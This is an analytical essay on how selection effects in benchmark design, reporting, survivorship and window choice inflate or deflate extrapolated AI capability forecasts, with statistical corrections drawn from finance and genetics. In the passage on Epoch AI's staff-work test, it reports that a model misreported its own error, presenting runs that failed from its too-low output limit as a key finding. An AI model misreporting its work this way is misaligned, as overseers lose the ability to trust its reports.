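# Selection effects in which AI capability trends get tracked and extrapolated

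## How a capability trend becomes a forecast, and where selection enters

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence start from a chart that plots a capability metric, which is any number used to track what AI systems can do, against time. A forecaster draws a line through the points and extends it past the last one. Most capability metrics are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and some are indices that combine many benchmarks into one scale. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, includes extrapolating trends in its list of forecasting methods and names two organisations that track them: Epoch AI, which collects data on computing power and model performance, and METR, which tests how well AI systems carry out tasks by themselves.

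The points on such a chart are not a random sample, because people chose the tasks, decided which scores to publish, and picked this chart over others, often knowing how its numbers had been moving. A selection effect is the distortion that arises when the cases an observer sees have been filtered by something related to the result. Its best-known form is survivorship bias, in which the cases that stalled, failed or dropped out are missing from the record. For example, an investor who averages the returns of the funds still open today leaves out the ones that did badly enough to close.

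### From a set of tasks to a date

SWE-bench, a test of software repair, has been through the whole process. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (*SWE-bench*, 2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They selected accepted changes that resolved a reported problem and also altered the project's tests. They then ran the tests and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. A model receives the problem report and the code, writes a fix, and succeeds if the tests pass. Jimenez and colleagues wanted tasks hard enough that existing models would fail them, with answers that a computer could check. The best model they tried, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

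OpenAI filtered the tasks further in August 2024. According to its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of them for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and the company kept 500. The same model, GPT-4o, solved 33.2% of the new set, about twice the 16% it solved of the old one. OpenAI attributed the increase mainly to removing impossible tasks, because scores rose even among tasks of similar difficulty.

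The scaffold around a model matters about as much. This is the software that gives the model tools and prompts and may let it try a task several times. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a plain scaffold, where it scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified. The best public entry with the same model scored 62.2%.

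Pimpale and colleagues then made a forecast using only frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had outscored. They extended the frontier trend, the path of these best scores over time, by fitting two curves. A straight line, R = a·t + b, links a model's release date t to its rating R on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. An S-shaped curve, S = 1/(1 + exp(−(c·R + d))), links that rating to the benchmark score S, which cannot pass 100%. Combining the curves gives a predicted score for any future date. They expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to reach 90% around March 2026 with the best public scaffolds, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027.

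When a metric y has no ceiling, forecasters can directly extrapolate its drift, the average change in log y per period. If the drift is μ, the forecast is log y(T + τ) = log y(T) + μτ, where T is the date of the last data point and τ is the forecast distance, the time from T to the date being forecast. An error in μ causes an error in log y that grows in proportion to τ, so the error in y compounds. For example, over three years a quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 35-fold, while one that doubles every six months grows 64-fold.

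Pimpale and colleagues call their 90% threshold arbitrary. But in 2024, OpenAI used the same benchmark as one of several tests to judge whether a model had reached "Medium" risk for autonomy under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

At this step, a forecast moves from the metric to the target capability, the ability or event being forecast, which the metric only stands in for. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives two conditions for a high score to indicate wider ability: the model must not have trained on the test data, and it must have learned the concepts that the test's makers had in mind. Even when both conditions hold, the success rate matters. METR's main metric, the time horizon, is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR (2026)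 warns that a 50% horizon of some number of hours does not mean people can hand over all shorter tasks to AI, since some are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Similarly, Epoch AI says it would not be surprising to find real-world tasks well under an hour long that AI has yet to automate, even when the measured horizon is about an hour.

### Where cases drop out

Selection starts with the choice of tasks. METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within one or two years, and it acknowledges that this may introduce selection bias. Such a set leaves out tasks that models can already do and tasks that look decades away. If the designers guess well, scores will start low and climb steeply within a few years, regardless of progress on the omitted tasks. Some developers also test candidate questions on the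 best models available and keep the ones the models get wrong. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, gives Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, as an example.

Selection also enters through the results, because not every model gets a score on every metric. METR notes on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that limited capacity may lead it to skip some releases entirely. Companies have stronger motives to be selective. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) argues that competition for the top score has left benchmarks open to gaming and selective reporting. A frontier trend also filters results by definition, since only a model that beats the record moves the line, which means the line can flatten but cannot fall.

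Benchmarks also drop out of the record when scores get high. A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best systems because they all score near its ceiling, and it is retired when people stop running, reporting or plotting it. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many of the unsolved tasks had faulty tests and that some of the answers had appeared in the models' training data. These are good reasons to retire the benchmark, but they make it hard to tell in which direction its removal skews the trend. Retiring it removes a period of slow progress from the record, but part of that slowness came from the broken tasks. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, then withdrew that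 recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after finding that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

The last selection happens when the forecaster chooses which trend to extend and from what starting date. For instance, *The “Length” of “Horizons”* reports that METR's time horizon was the main input to the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Pimpale and colleagues say they chose benchmarks that capture economically valuable skills, are difficult but easy to check, and are popular. Choosing popular benchmarks can bias the selection toward trends that show progress, since a benchmark whose scores stay flat for years is unlikely to become popular.

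Forecasters also have a lot of freedom in choosing the time window. Research on computer Go goes back more than half a century, but someone who plots one laboratory's results on one rating scale, over the four years around the success of DeepMind's AlphaGo program, may well find a smooth line where most of the world saw a sudden jump.

### The charge and the replies to it

Together, these filters support the criticism that forecasters extrapolate only the metrics that happened to grow fast. Of the many metrics that exist, the flat ones get no forecasts, and the steep ones are steep partly by luck, so they should look less steep when someone measures them again (regression to the mean).

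An early version of the objection applied to the method as well as the metric. METR's 2025 paper reported that the time horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, even though budgets, techniques and the number of competing companies had changed a great deal over that period. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader found this regularity suspicious. The reader suggested that perhaps many people had tried many ways of forecasting AI progress and nobody had published the ones that showed no neat trend, so the published trend was a chance correlation. Another participant replied that computing power, data and efficiency had all risen over the period, so almost any chart of capability against time would slope upward. That explains why the trend rises better than it explains why the rise is so steady. The reader had offered the selection explanation as one of several possibilities,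 and did not point to any discarded attempts.

Defenders of extrapolation reply that the critics offer no better method. In a 2026 essay, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander grants that every exponential trend must level off eventually, but notes that forecasters have repeatedly predicted the levelling too early. His examples include official projections of birth rates and solar power. He argues that forecasters without a model of what drives a trend should default to Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current run of AI progress from 2019, which gives a median of seven more years. If the chance that the run reaches a total length of L years is 7/L, the chance that it ends within the next two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. Alexander says he is unsure what that distribution means for AI.

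Alexander's argument from Lindy's law is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that a trend must slow down just because it is steep, but it is a weaker answer to concerns about selection effects. Lindy's law works for an observer who comes across a process at a random point in its life, like the walker in Alexander's example who happens upon a geyser. Forecasters instead tend to notice a trend when it is moving fast, which may be a poor guide to how much longer it will last. Alexander also picked his examples because those trends went on longer than expected, although he does mention the airspeed record, which stopped rising.

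*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* defends extrapolation more cautiously, arguing that several independent trend lines can corroborate one another and that forecasters can lower their confidence when the lines diverge. How much this helps depends on how independent the trend lines are. If the designers of twenty benchmarks all looked for tasks just beyond the reach of the same models, twenty matching curves may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

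The alternative is to forecast from first principles, by estimating how hard a task is and what resources it demands. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation is often more reliable for predicting the rate of progress on tasks that AI already does at some minimal level, but that first-principles reasoning is much better for tasks that AI cannot do at all. In his own first-principles calculation, he takes 10^45 operations as an upper bound on the computation evolution could have used to find the brain's learning algorithm, and estimates that people had used up to 10^30 on AI so far. He spreads the probability of success evenly across the 15 powers of ten in between. A thousandfold increase in computation by 2030 would cover three of the 15, giving a 20% chance of success, which he halves to allow for errors in the model. The filters described above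 don't affect this result because it uses no benchmark, but it would change substantially with different bounds or a different spread.

Erdil also argues that extrapolation can underestimate progress, the opposite of the usual criticism. He reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, which omits programming, mathematics and question answering. Anyone who extended that year's trends would have missed most of what followed. Selection can therefore make a forecast too slow when nobody has yet built a metric for the abilities about to arrive, as well as too fast when it favours fast-improving metrics.

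### What evidence would count

The natural test is a hindcast (or backtest), a forecast made from data up to a past date and checked against what followed. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran hindcasts on the costs of many technologies. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a small one for a stitched index, a single capability scale estimated from many benchmarks that share some of the same models. Pimpale and colleagues used hindcasts to choose among six forecasting methods, but some of their test windows were only two months long, too short to provide much evidence about errors several years ahead.

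If selection biases forecasts upward, hindcasts of the trends people chose to extend should overshoot on average, and by most where the trend had been steepest. Errors that fall evenly on both sides, or mostly on the low side, would count against this explanation. An overshoot alone would not prove it, because progress might have slowed everywhere at once. Testing it requires comparing the chosen trends with the neglected ones over the same years, using a sampling frame, which is a list of all the cases from which a sample could come. For benchmarks, that might be every one published in a given year, including those that nobody ran again. A hindcast restricted to metrics still in use omits the same cases as the forecast it is meant to check.

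Measuring the gap between a metric and the target capability requires a separate test, with tasks drawn at random from the work in question. METR has found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. If both horizons double every seven months, a gap of that size moves the forecast date back by a constant three to four years. If the neglected tasks improve more slowly, the delay grows the further ahead the forecast reaches.

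## How picking the steepest trend inflates a forecast

A metric can top a ranking of growth rates because the ability it measures improves unusually fast, because its scores happened to jump during the years on record, or both. Only the first is a reason to expect the same pace in future. Separating the two statistically requires estimates of how much metrics differ in their true rates of progress and how noisy their records are.

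### From the measured slope to the expected one

Take a group of metrics and call each one's true drift, in doublings a year, its true slope θ. Suppose that θ varies across the group with mean M and variance S². A forecaster cannot observe θ, only an estimate x = θ + e, where the error e averages zero, has variance V and is unrelated to θ. The estimates are more spread out than the true slopes, with variance S² + V. The covariance of x and θ is just S², because the error adds nothing to it. The best straight-line prediction of θ from x has a slope equal to that covariance divided by the variance of x, which gives:

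expected θ, given x = M + [S² / (S² + V)] × (x − M)

If θ and e both follow normal distributions, the formula gives the exact average of θ among metrics with estimate x. The fraction in brackets lies between 0 and 1, so the formula moves every estimate towards the group's mean. This adjustment, called shrinkage, is stronger when the record is noisier.

If M, S and V are known, the formula still holds for a metric that someone picked for having the highest x, because the other metrics' lower estimates add no information about its θ. However, this selection biases the raw estimate upward. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies experiments that compare several treatments, explains that each treatment's measured average is unbiased until somebody selects the highest one. The highest averages come disproportionately from treatments whose random errors were large and positive.

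Geneticists face the same problem when they search the genome for variants linked to a trait, and they often use a more general correction called Tweedie's formula. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* gives it for estimates with an error variance of one. For any error variance V, the corrected estimate is x + V × (d/dx) log p(x), where p is the distribution of all the estimates. If p is normal with mean M and variance S² + V, the derivative is −(x − M)/(S² + V), which gives the shrinkage formula again. Tweedie's formula needs only the distribution of the estimates, which a forecaster can see, and not that of the true slopes. According to *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), it suits cases with many estimates. Twenty benchmarks would be too few to estimate the shape of p well at its upper end, where the steepest trends are.

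### Twenty metrics

Suppose a forecaster has 20 metrics whose true slopes average M = 0.5 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of S = 0.3. Each metric's yearly changes vary around its true slope with a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings. The forecaster estimates each slope by averaging five yearly changes, so V = 0.6²/5 = 0.072. The fraction in the formula is then 0.09/0.162, or about 0.56. These numbers are invented, and anyone correcting a real forecast would have to estimate them from data.

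The remaining step is to find how far the steepest of 20 estimates tends to stand above the mean. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution:

(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹[1 − 1/N] + γ × Z⁻¹[1 − 1/(N·e)]

Here Z⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, γ is about 0.577 and e is the base of natural logarithms. For N = 20, the approximation gives 1.90, slightly more than the exact value of 1.87. The estimated slopes have a standard deviation of √0.162, or about 0.40, so the steepest averages 0.5 + 1.87 × 0.40, or about 1.25 doublings a year. The true slope of that trend averages only 0.5 + 0.56 × 0.75, or about 0.92, by the shrinkage formula.

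A forecaster who extends the measured slope for five years will therefore overshoot by about 1.7 doublings on average, a factor of roughly 3.2. A 32-fold increase that appears to be four years away is more likely to take about five and a half. In this model, the starting point needs no correction, because the lucky jumps really happened and the gains are permanent. The forecast overshoots because it assumes similar luck every year from now on.

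### Picking on noise and picking on speed

In the example, the steepest metric's measured growth is 1.25 doublings a year. Shrinkage lowers this to 0.92, which is still above the average metric's 0.5. Discussions of selection often conflate these two gaps. The first comes from selecting on noise, and it makes the forecast of that metric too high. The second comes from selecting a metric that really does grow faster, so it doesn't bias a forecast of that metric, but it misleads anyone who treats the metric as a guide to capabilities nobody measured. Over five years, the second gap comes to about 2.1 doublings.

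Better data affects the two gaps differently. If k is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, picking on noise adds k × V/√(S² + V) to the slope and picking on speed adds k × S²/√(S² + V). The table applies these expressions to the example and to three variations that each change one number.

| Case | Steepest estimate, doublings a year | Its expected true slope | Five-year error from noise, doublings | Five-year gap to the average metric, doublings |
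|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 metrics, five yearly changes, volatility 0.6 | 1.25 | 0.92 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Ten yearly changes | 1.16 | 0.97 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 100 metrics | 1.51 | 1.06 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Volatility 0.2 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 0.2 | 2.7 |

Doubling the length of the record roughly halves the error from noise, and cutting the volatility to a third nearly removes that error. Both changes widen the gap between the chosen metric's true growth rate and that of a typical metric, because a forecaster with better data is more likely to pick the metric that is truly fastest. A very regular trend is therefore reasonable evidence that its slope was not a fluke, but its regularity doesn't show that it is typical of what AI systems do.

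How much the second gap matters depends on the target capability. It doesn't matter for a forecast of a score on SWE-bench Verified. For a capability with no metric of its own and no known connection to the chosen metric, the best guess is M, however steep the chosen metric's trend looks. Most targets fall in between. If the target's true slope correlates with the metric's at r, and both slopes vary equally across the group, the formula becomes M + r × [S²/(S² + V)] × (x − M). With r = 0.5, the steepest metric in the example would imply about 0.71 doublings a year for the target.

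Shrinkage can also go too far. *Valuing Winners* warns that pulling estimates towards the overall mean biases them downward when one option is far better than the rest, and that a small group gives only a noisy estimate of S². Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), who work on large-scale online experiments at Meta, add in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that such corrections are sensitive to the assumed distribution of true effects. If a metric's true slope were 1.25, the formula would put the five-year forecast 1.7 doublings too low. Shrinking a metric towards the group is also inappropriate when there is a separate reason to think it doesn't belong there, such as a large increase in spending on the skill it measures.

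### When the slow series disappear

Suppose the forecaster no longer sees all 20 metrics, because the five with the lowest measured slopes are missing. The remaining 15 have measured slopes averaging about 0.66 and true slopes averaging about 0.59. A forecaster who uses 0.66 for M will shrink the steepest metric to 0.99 instead of the correct 0.92. Survivorship therefore distorts the correction as well as the forecast, because it raises the average towards which the correction pulls.

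Finance has the best-studied cases, because many commercial databases leave out funds that have closed or merged. Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues (1992) showed in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* that this omission could explain evidence that funds with good past returns go on to have good future ones. In a sample of only survivors, the relationship between volatility and returns makes performance look predictable, and in their numerical examples the effect was strong enough to account for the published evidence.

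Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser (1997), in *The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias*, closely replicated the simulation. They simulated four years of returns for 600 funds, none of which had any skill. The funds differed in how strongly they followed the market and in how much their returns varied for other reasons. Each year the worst 10% of the remaining funds dropped out, which left 393 at the end. Over 5,000 runs, when the survivors were sorted into two groups by one year's performance, the better group still tended to do better the next year.

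This happens because funds differ in volatility. Volatile funds are more likely to have a terrible year and disappear, so the ones still in the sample are those that avoided one, and their average return looks high in every year. They are also overrepresented at the top of any single year's ranking, so a high rank appears to predict success.

Volatile survivors are also common at the bottom of the ranking, which gave Hendricks and colleagues a way to test for the bias. When they sorted the simulated funds into eight groups, the relationship was J-shaped, with the lowest group doing better the following year than the groups just above it. Among real funds, the following year's performance rose almost steadily from the worst group to the best. The researchers concluded that performance did persist in the short run and that survivorship, though a possible explanation, had not created the pattern.

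Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, measured survivorship bias in all known diversified US equity funds from 1962 to 1995. Of 2,071 funds, 725 had disappeared by the end, and these had performed about 4% a year worse than the survivors. Leaving them out raised average annual performance by only 0.07% in one-year samples, but by about 1% in samples longer than 15 years.

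Whether the bias grows with the length of the sample depends on the rule that decides which funds close. If a fund closes whenever its return R in a single year falls below some level b, the survivors' average return exceeds the true mean μ by E(R | R > b) − μ, the average return above the cut-off minus the average of all returns. Carhart and colleagues proved that this bias is the same for samples of any length. If people tracking a capability metric with a drift of 0.5 doublings a year and a volatility of 0.6 abandon every series that fails to grow in some year, about a fifth of the series vanish annually, and the rest show an average of 0.71 doublings a year. All of the extra 0.21 is luck, since every series has the same drift. When closure depends on several years of results, as it seems to for US funds, the bias typically grows with the length of the sample, though ever more slowly.

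The closing rule also changes how survivorship affects the evidence that good performance persists. Survivorship strengthened that evidence in the simulation with yearly cuts, but restricting the real data to survivors weakened it. If closure depends on several years of combined performance, a fund that had a bad year remains in the sample only if better years made up for it, so the survivors' records contain many reversals. Anyone who suspects survivorship in a set of AI benchmarks would need to know why people stopped running the missing ones before saying which direction it biases the trend.

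Adding the missing series back with their measured slopes unadjusted creates a different error. Linnainmaa (2010), in *Reverse Survivorship Bias*, notes that funds often disappear after a run of bad luck, so their final records make them look worse than they were. He estimates that this lowers the average measured performance of funds by about 1% a year. An abandoned benchmark's record could understate its true trend in the same way. Suppose a benchmark in the 20-metric example showed no growth for two years and its users then stopped using it. With only two yearly changes, V is 0.18 and the fraction in the shrinkage formula is one third, so the benchmark's expected true slope is 0.33 doublings a year rather than zero.

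### Choosing the window, and the best of many backtests

Even a forecaster who tracks a single metric can introduce a selection effect by choosing where the trend starts. Suppose a metric has ten yearly changes, with a constant drift of 0.5 doublings per year and a volatility of 0.6. A forecaster who computes the average change over the last three, five and ten years and reports the highest will get 0.64 on average. Extrapolating that rate for five years overshoots by 0.7 doublings. A short recent window is the right choice if progress has actually sped up, but the steepest window will often look like an acceleration even when the drift is constant, as it is here.

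Investors face a much more severe version of this problem because a computer can test thousands of trading rules on the same price history. Bailey and colleagues studied what happens when someone runs many such backtests and reports the one with the highest Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of those returns. If every strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, estimates from one year of data vary around zero with a standard deviation of about one, and the best of ten strategies will show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.57 on average.

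As the years of data y increase, the expected maximum Sharpe ratio falls in proportion to 1/√y, but trying more strategies cancels the benefit. If every strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, trying seven on two years of data is enough to expect a best result of 1. With five years of data, it takes 45. Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 daily prices at random and searched 8,800 trading rules that differed in which day of the month to buy or sell, how long to hold and when to cut losses. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a significance test that didn't account for the search gave a less than 1% chance that the true ratio was below zero.

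They also simulated random series of 1,000 steps, picked the best performer on the first half, and followed it through the second. The winners' Sharpe ratios ranged from 1.2 to 2.6 in the first half and from about −1.5 to 1.5, centred on zero, in the second. When they altered the series so that gains tended to reverse later, the best past performers went on to do worse than the others. A benchmark with a ceiling has a little of this property, since a score already close to 100% has less room to rise.

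*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) proposes a correction that lowers confidence in a result the more attempts were made to find it, and also adjusts for non-normal returns. Outsiders can make little use of it unless the researcher discloses the number of attempts, which almost never happens in finance.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Kacper Saks, an engineer who builds trading systems, has applied this reasoning to AI timelines. *The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026) argues that the major forecasts fit a curve to a chosen period, extend it, and report uncertainty ranges that ignore how many versions the forecaster might have tried. Saks adapted the deflated Sharpe ratio to widen those ranges. He chose to test the method on Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 projection of AI-researcher-level systems by 2027. Before computing anything, he publicly predicted that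 the range would widen by a factor of at least 2.3. The actual factor was 1.285, a much smaller correction than he had expected despite his knowledge of the finance literature. Saks reports this as a failure of his expectation, not of the method.

Saks acknowledges several limits to applying the financial correction to AI forecasts. The correction assumes that returns are independent and that their distribution stays the same over time, and AI progress meets neither condition. Forecasters rarely disclose how many versions they tried, and often nobody could count them from the published work. His method also widens the range around a forecast without moving its centre, so it doesn't correct the upward bias from picking the steepest slope.

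The largest difference between AI trends and the strategies in the backtest simulations is their average. The simulated strategies had no merit, so the winner's expected performance was zero. Growing inputs push most AI metrics upward, so their average slope is very likely positive. The appropriate correction therefore moves a steep trend towards that average. Dismissing the whole slope as an artefact would make the forecast too low, just as extending all of it would make the forecast too high.

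Benchmarks are also less independent than the formula for the maximum assumes, because many of them test the same models. A strong release lifts most scores in the same year. If half of V in the 20-metric example came from such shared jumps, the error from picking on noise would fall from 0.33 to 0.19 doublings a year, because a jump common to every metric doesn't change their ranking. But the shared jumps would still shift all 20 slopes together, with a standard deviation of 0.19 doublings a year, and shrinking the slopes towards their own average would not remove that error.

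Funds drop out of the record because of poor results, but benchmarks can drop out through either stagnation or saturation. Saturation removes fast-rising series, so the net bias could go either way. AI companies also compete on well-known benchmarks and can direct training towards them, whereas analysts' attention doesn't make a fund better at picking stocks. A metric picked for its steep slope may therefore keep rising quickly. In that case, shrinking the slope towards the average would make the forecast of its score too low, and the score would become a worse guide to other capabilities.

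## Checking how the benchmarks were chosen

Shrinkage adjusts for luck in a measured slope, but not for how designers picked the tasks, which can make a slope steep for reasons unrelated to the target capability. A forecaster has to check the benchmark's documentation for such selection effects, starting with how hard a task had to be for designers to include it.

### Tasks that current models fail

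Suppose a system of ability θ solves every task in a benchmark with difficulty below θ. Its score then rises at the rate f(θ) × dθ/dt, where f(θ) is the density of tasks at difficulty θ. Designers determine f when they choose the tasks. If they choose many tasks of similar difficulty, the score will climb steeply as ability passes that difficulty, even if ability grows at a constant pace.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) selected its questions by first testing them on existing models. Every question went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and those without images also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass with one correct answer, in case a model had guessed. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that passed. After expert review, the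 public set contained 2,500.

The filter models had therefore scored close to zero on these questions before the benchmark existed. When Phan and colleagues tested the same models on the finished set, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. This is regression to the mean, since a model that only sometimes gets a question right can fail the filter and pass the retest. If p is its chance of answering a question correctly on one attempt, its expected retest score on the questions it failed is E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p]. Suppose a model has a 50% chance on a fifth of the submitted questions and no chance on the rest. It would score 10% on the whole pool and, without having improved, about 5.6% on a second attempt at the questions it got wrong.

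Guessing also adds noise to the scores. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, so random guesses on these would earn up to about 5 points, more than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro scored. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

A new model can also gain from the filter because it fails different questions than the old models do. Suppose an old model solves 40 out of 100 questions, and an equally able new model also solves 40, of which 25 are the same. Removing the 40 that the old model solved leaves 60, and the new model solves 15 of those. The new model then scores 25% and the old model 0%. For Humanity's Last Exam this effect was probably small. Grok 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which were not used in the filter, scored 3.0% and 6.6%, within the range of the models that were. Filtering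 with several models tends to leave questions that are hard for all of them.

*Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) gives 46.9% as the best score without tools, by Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so the best score in late 2026 is probably higher. Regression to the mean can explain only a few points of the rise from 8.0%. Most of the rise is real progress on these questions, but filtering the questions lowered the curve's starting point. Forecasters can reduce this distortion by fitting the trend without the models used for filtering, since the selection pushed those models' scores down.

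The same filter lets in bad questions. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, and the question passes. Suppose 5% of submissions had wrong answers and all of them passed, while about 19% of all submissions passed (roughly the ratio of 13,000 to 70,000). Faulty questions would make up about 27% of what reached the expert reviewers. The reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. After later audits and corrections, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagree with the official answer on 15.4% of the public questions. Some of those answers may still be right, but scores could level off well below 100% while models keep improving.

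ARC-AGI-2 started with low scores for a different reason. In each puzzle, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) say they required at least two people to solve each task in the evaluation sets, but they do not mention removing tasks that named models could solve. They also designed the tasks to resist brute-force search, in which a program tries huge numbers of candidate rules, because such search had done well on the first version of the test. In a 2020 competition, the best entry solved 20% of the private tasks, and all the entries combined solved 49%.

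Designing a benchmark to resist a known technique lowered scores as effectively as filtering it question by question. OpenAI's o3, at its medium setting, scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. No other system in the first published ARC-AGI-2 results scored higher, and Chollet and colleagues generally treat scores below 5% as noise. No puzzle was chosen because a particular model had failed it on a particular attempt, so ARC-AGI-2 lacks the retest effect in Humanity's Last Exam.

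*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 competition scored 24.03%. The competition limited computing resources, so the best systems could do at least that well. The designers introduced an interactive successor in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that March, and by September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 99.9% on it.

The human baseline on ARC-AGI-2 depends on whether it describes the whole panel of testers or a typical person. Every task was solved by at least two people, which puts the panel's baseline at 100%, but individual testers solved only 66% of the test grids they attempted. A forecast of when AI "reaches human level" will give a later date if it uses the panel's baseline.

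Difficult benchmarks can also make forecasts of progress too slow. On ARC-AGI-1, the best score rose only from 20% in 2020 to about 34% in early 2024, while developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold. Within a year, a preview of o3 had scored 88% using a very large amount of computing power, far above what the earlier trend would have predicted. Forecasts based on the flat part of a benchmark's curve underestimate later progress, while those based on the steep part overestimate how long the pace can last.

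### Tasks that a computer can grade

Humanity's Last Exam bans open-ended questions, and SWE-bench admits only code changes that come with tests. Both rules allow answers to be graded automatically, which makes a benchmark cheap to run. Automatic grading also makes similar tasks easy to train on, because a company can let a model attempt a problem many times and reinforce the attempts that pass. Benchmarks therefore overrepresent the work on which training is most effective.

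Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that this matters most for forecasts of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. They say most evaluations of that ability use tasks whose success is easy to verify, and that AI has improved rapidly on those tasks. They see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended ones. Their evidence comes from CRUX, their project for testing AI on long, messy tasks, in which frontier agents wrote AI research papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

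Kapoor and colleagues have direct evidence of a gap, but they cannot tell from one round of rejected papers whether it is growing. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

The best further evidence for a gap comes from *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), in which Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and graded the output by the standards it applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. They were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test. The same model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems.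 The two percentages have different units, but the contrast shows that a near-perfect score on checkable problems is a poor guide to performance on the rest of a research job.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, and found that none met the standard for an employee.

*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* provides evidence against a *growing* gap, though only from a single task. It tested how well 12 models, released over three years, could reproduce a piece of research. The ability had seemed to appear suddenly, but giving credit for partial success showed a steady trend that was visible years earlier. The earliest attempts were so far off that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade. If this pattern is common, pass-or-fail verdicts like the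 reviewers' rejections could stay at "fail" for years while the work improves. But one task is weak support for a general claim, and even if open-ended work is improving steadily, other work may be improving faster.

Epoch AI's test also has a selection effect that works in the opposite direction from the usual one. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Suppose a model scores 100% on one of ten tasks and averages 65% on the other nine. Its overall average is 68.5%, and dropping the mastered task lowers it to 65%. If evaluators keep removing tasks that AI has learned to do, the average can stay flat while AI becomes able to do more and more of the job.

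There is a fairly strong case for forecasting a later date for open-ended work than the checkable benchmarks imply. The evidence does not settle whether the added delay should be fixed or should be longer for more distant forecasts.

### Scores that providers choose to publish

Even a well-chosen set of tasks can produce a biased record if companies see their scores before deciding which ones to publish. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, which rates models by having users vote between pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, and found that some companies tested many unreleased variants and published only the score of the one they preferred. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard. Google had 10 between January and March 2025, and the academic laboratories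 had none. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

They also ran the experiment themselves. Two identical copies of one small Cohere model received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Their simulation of picking the best of many variants is harder to use, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

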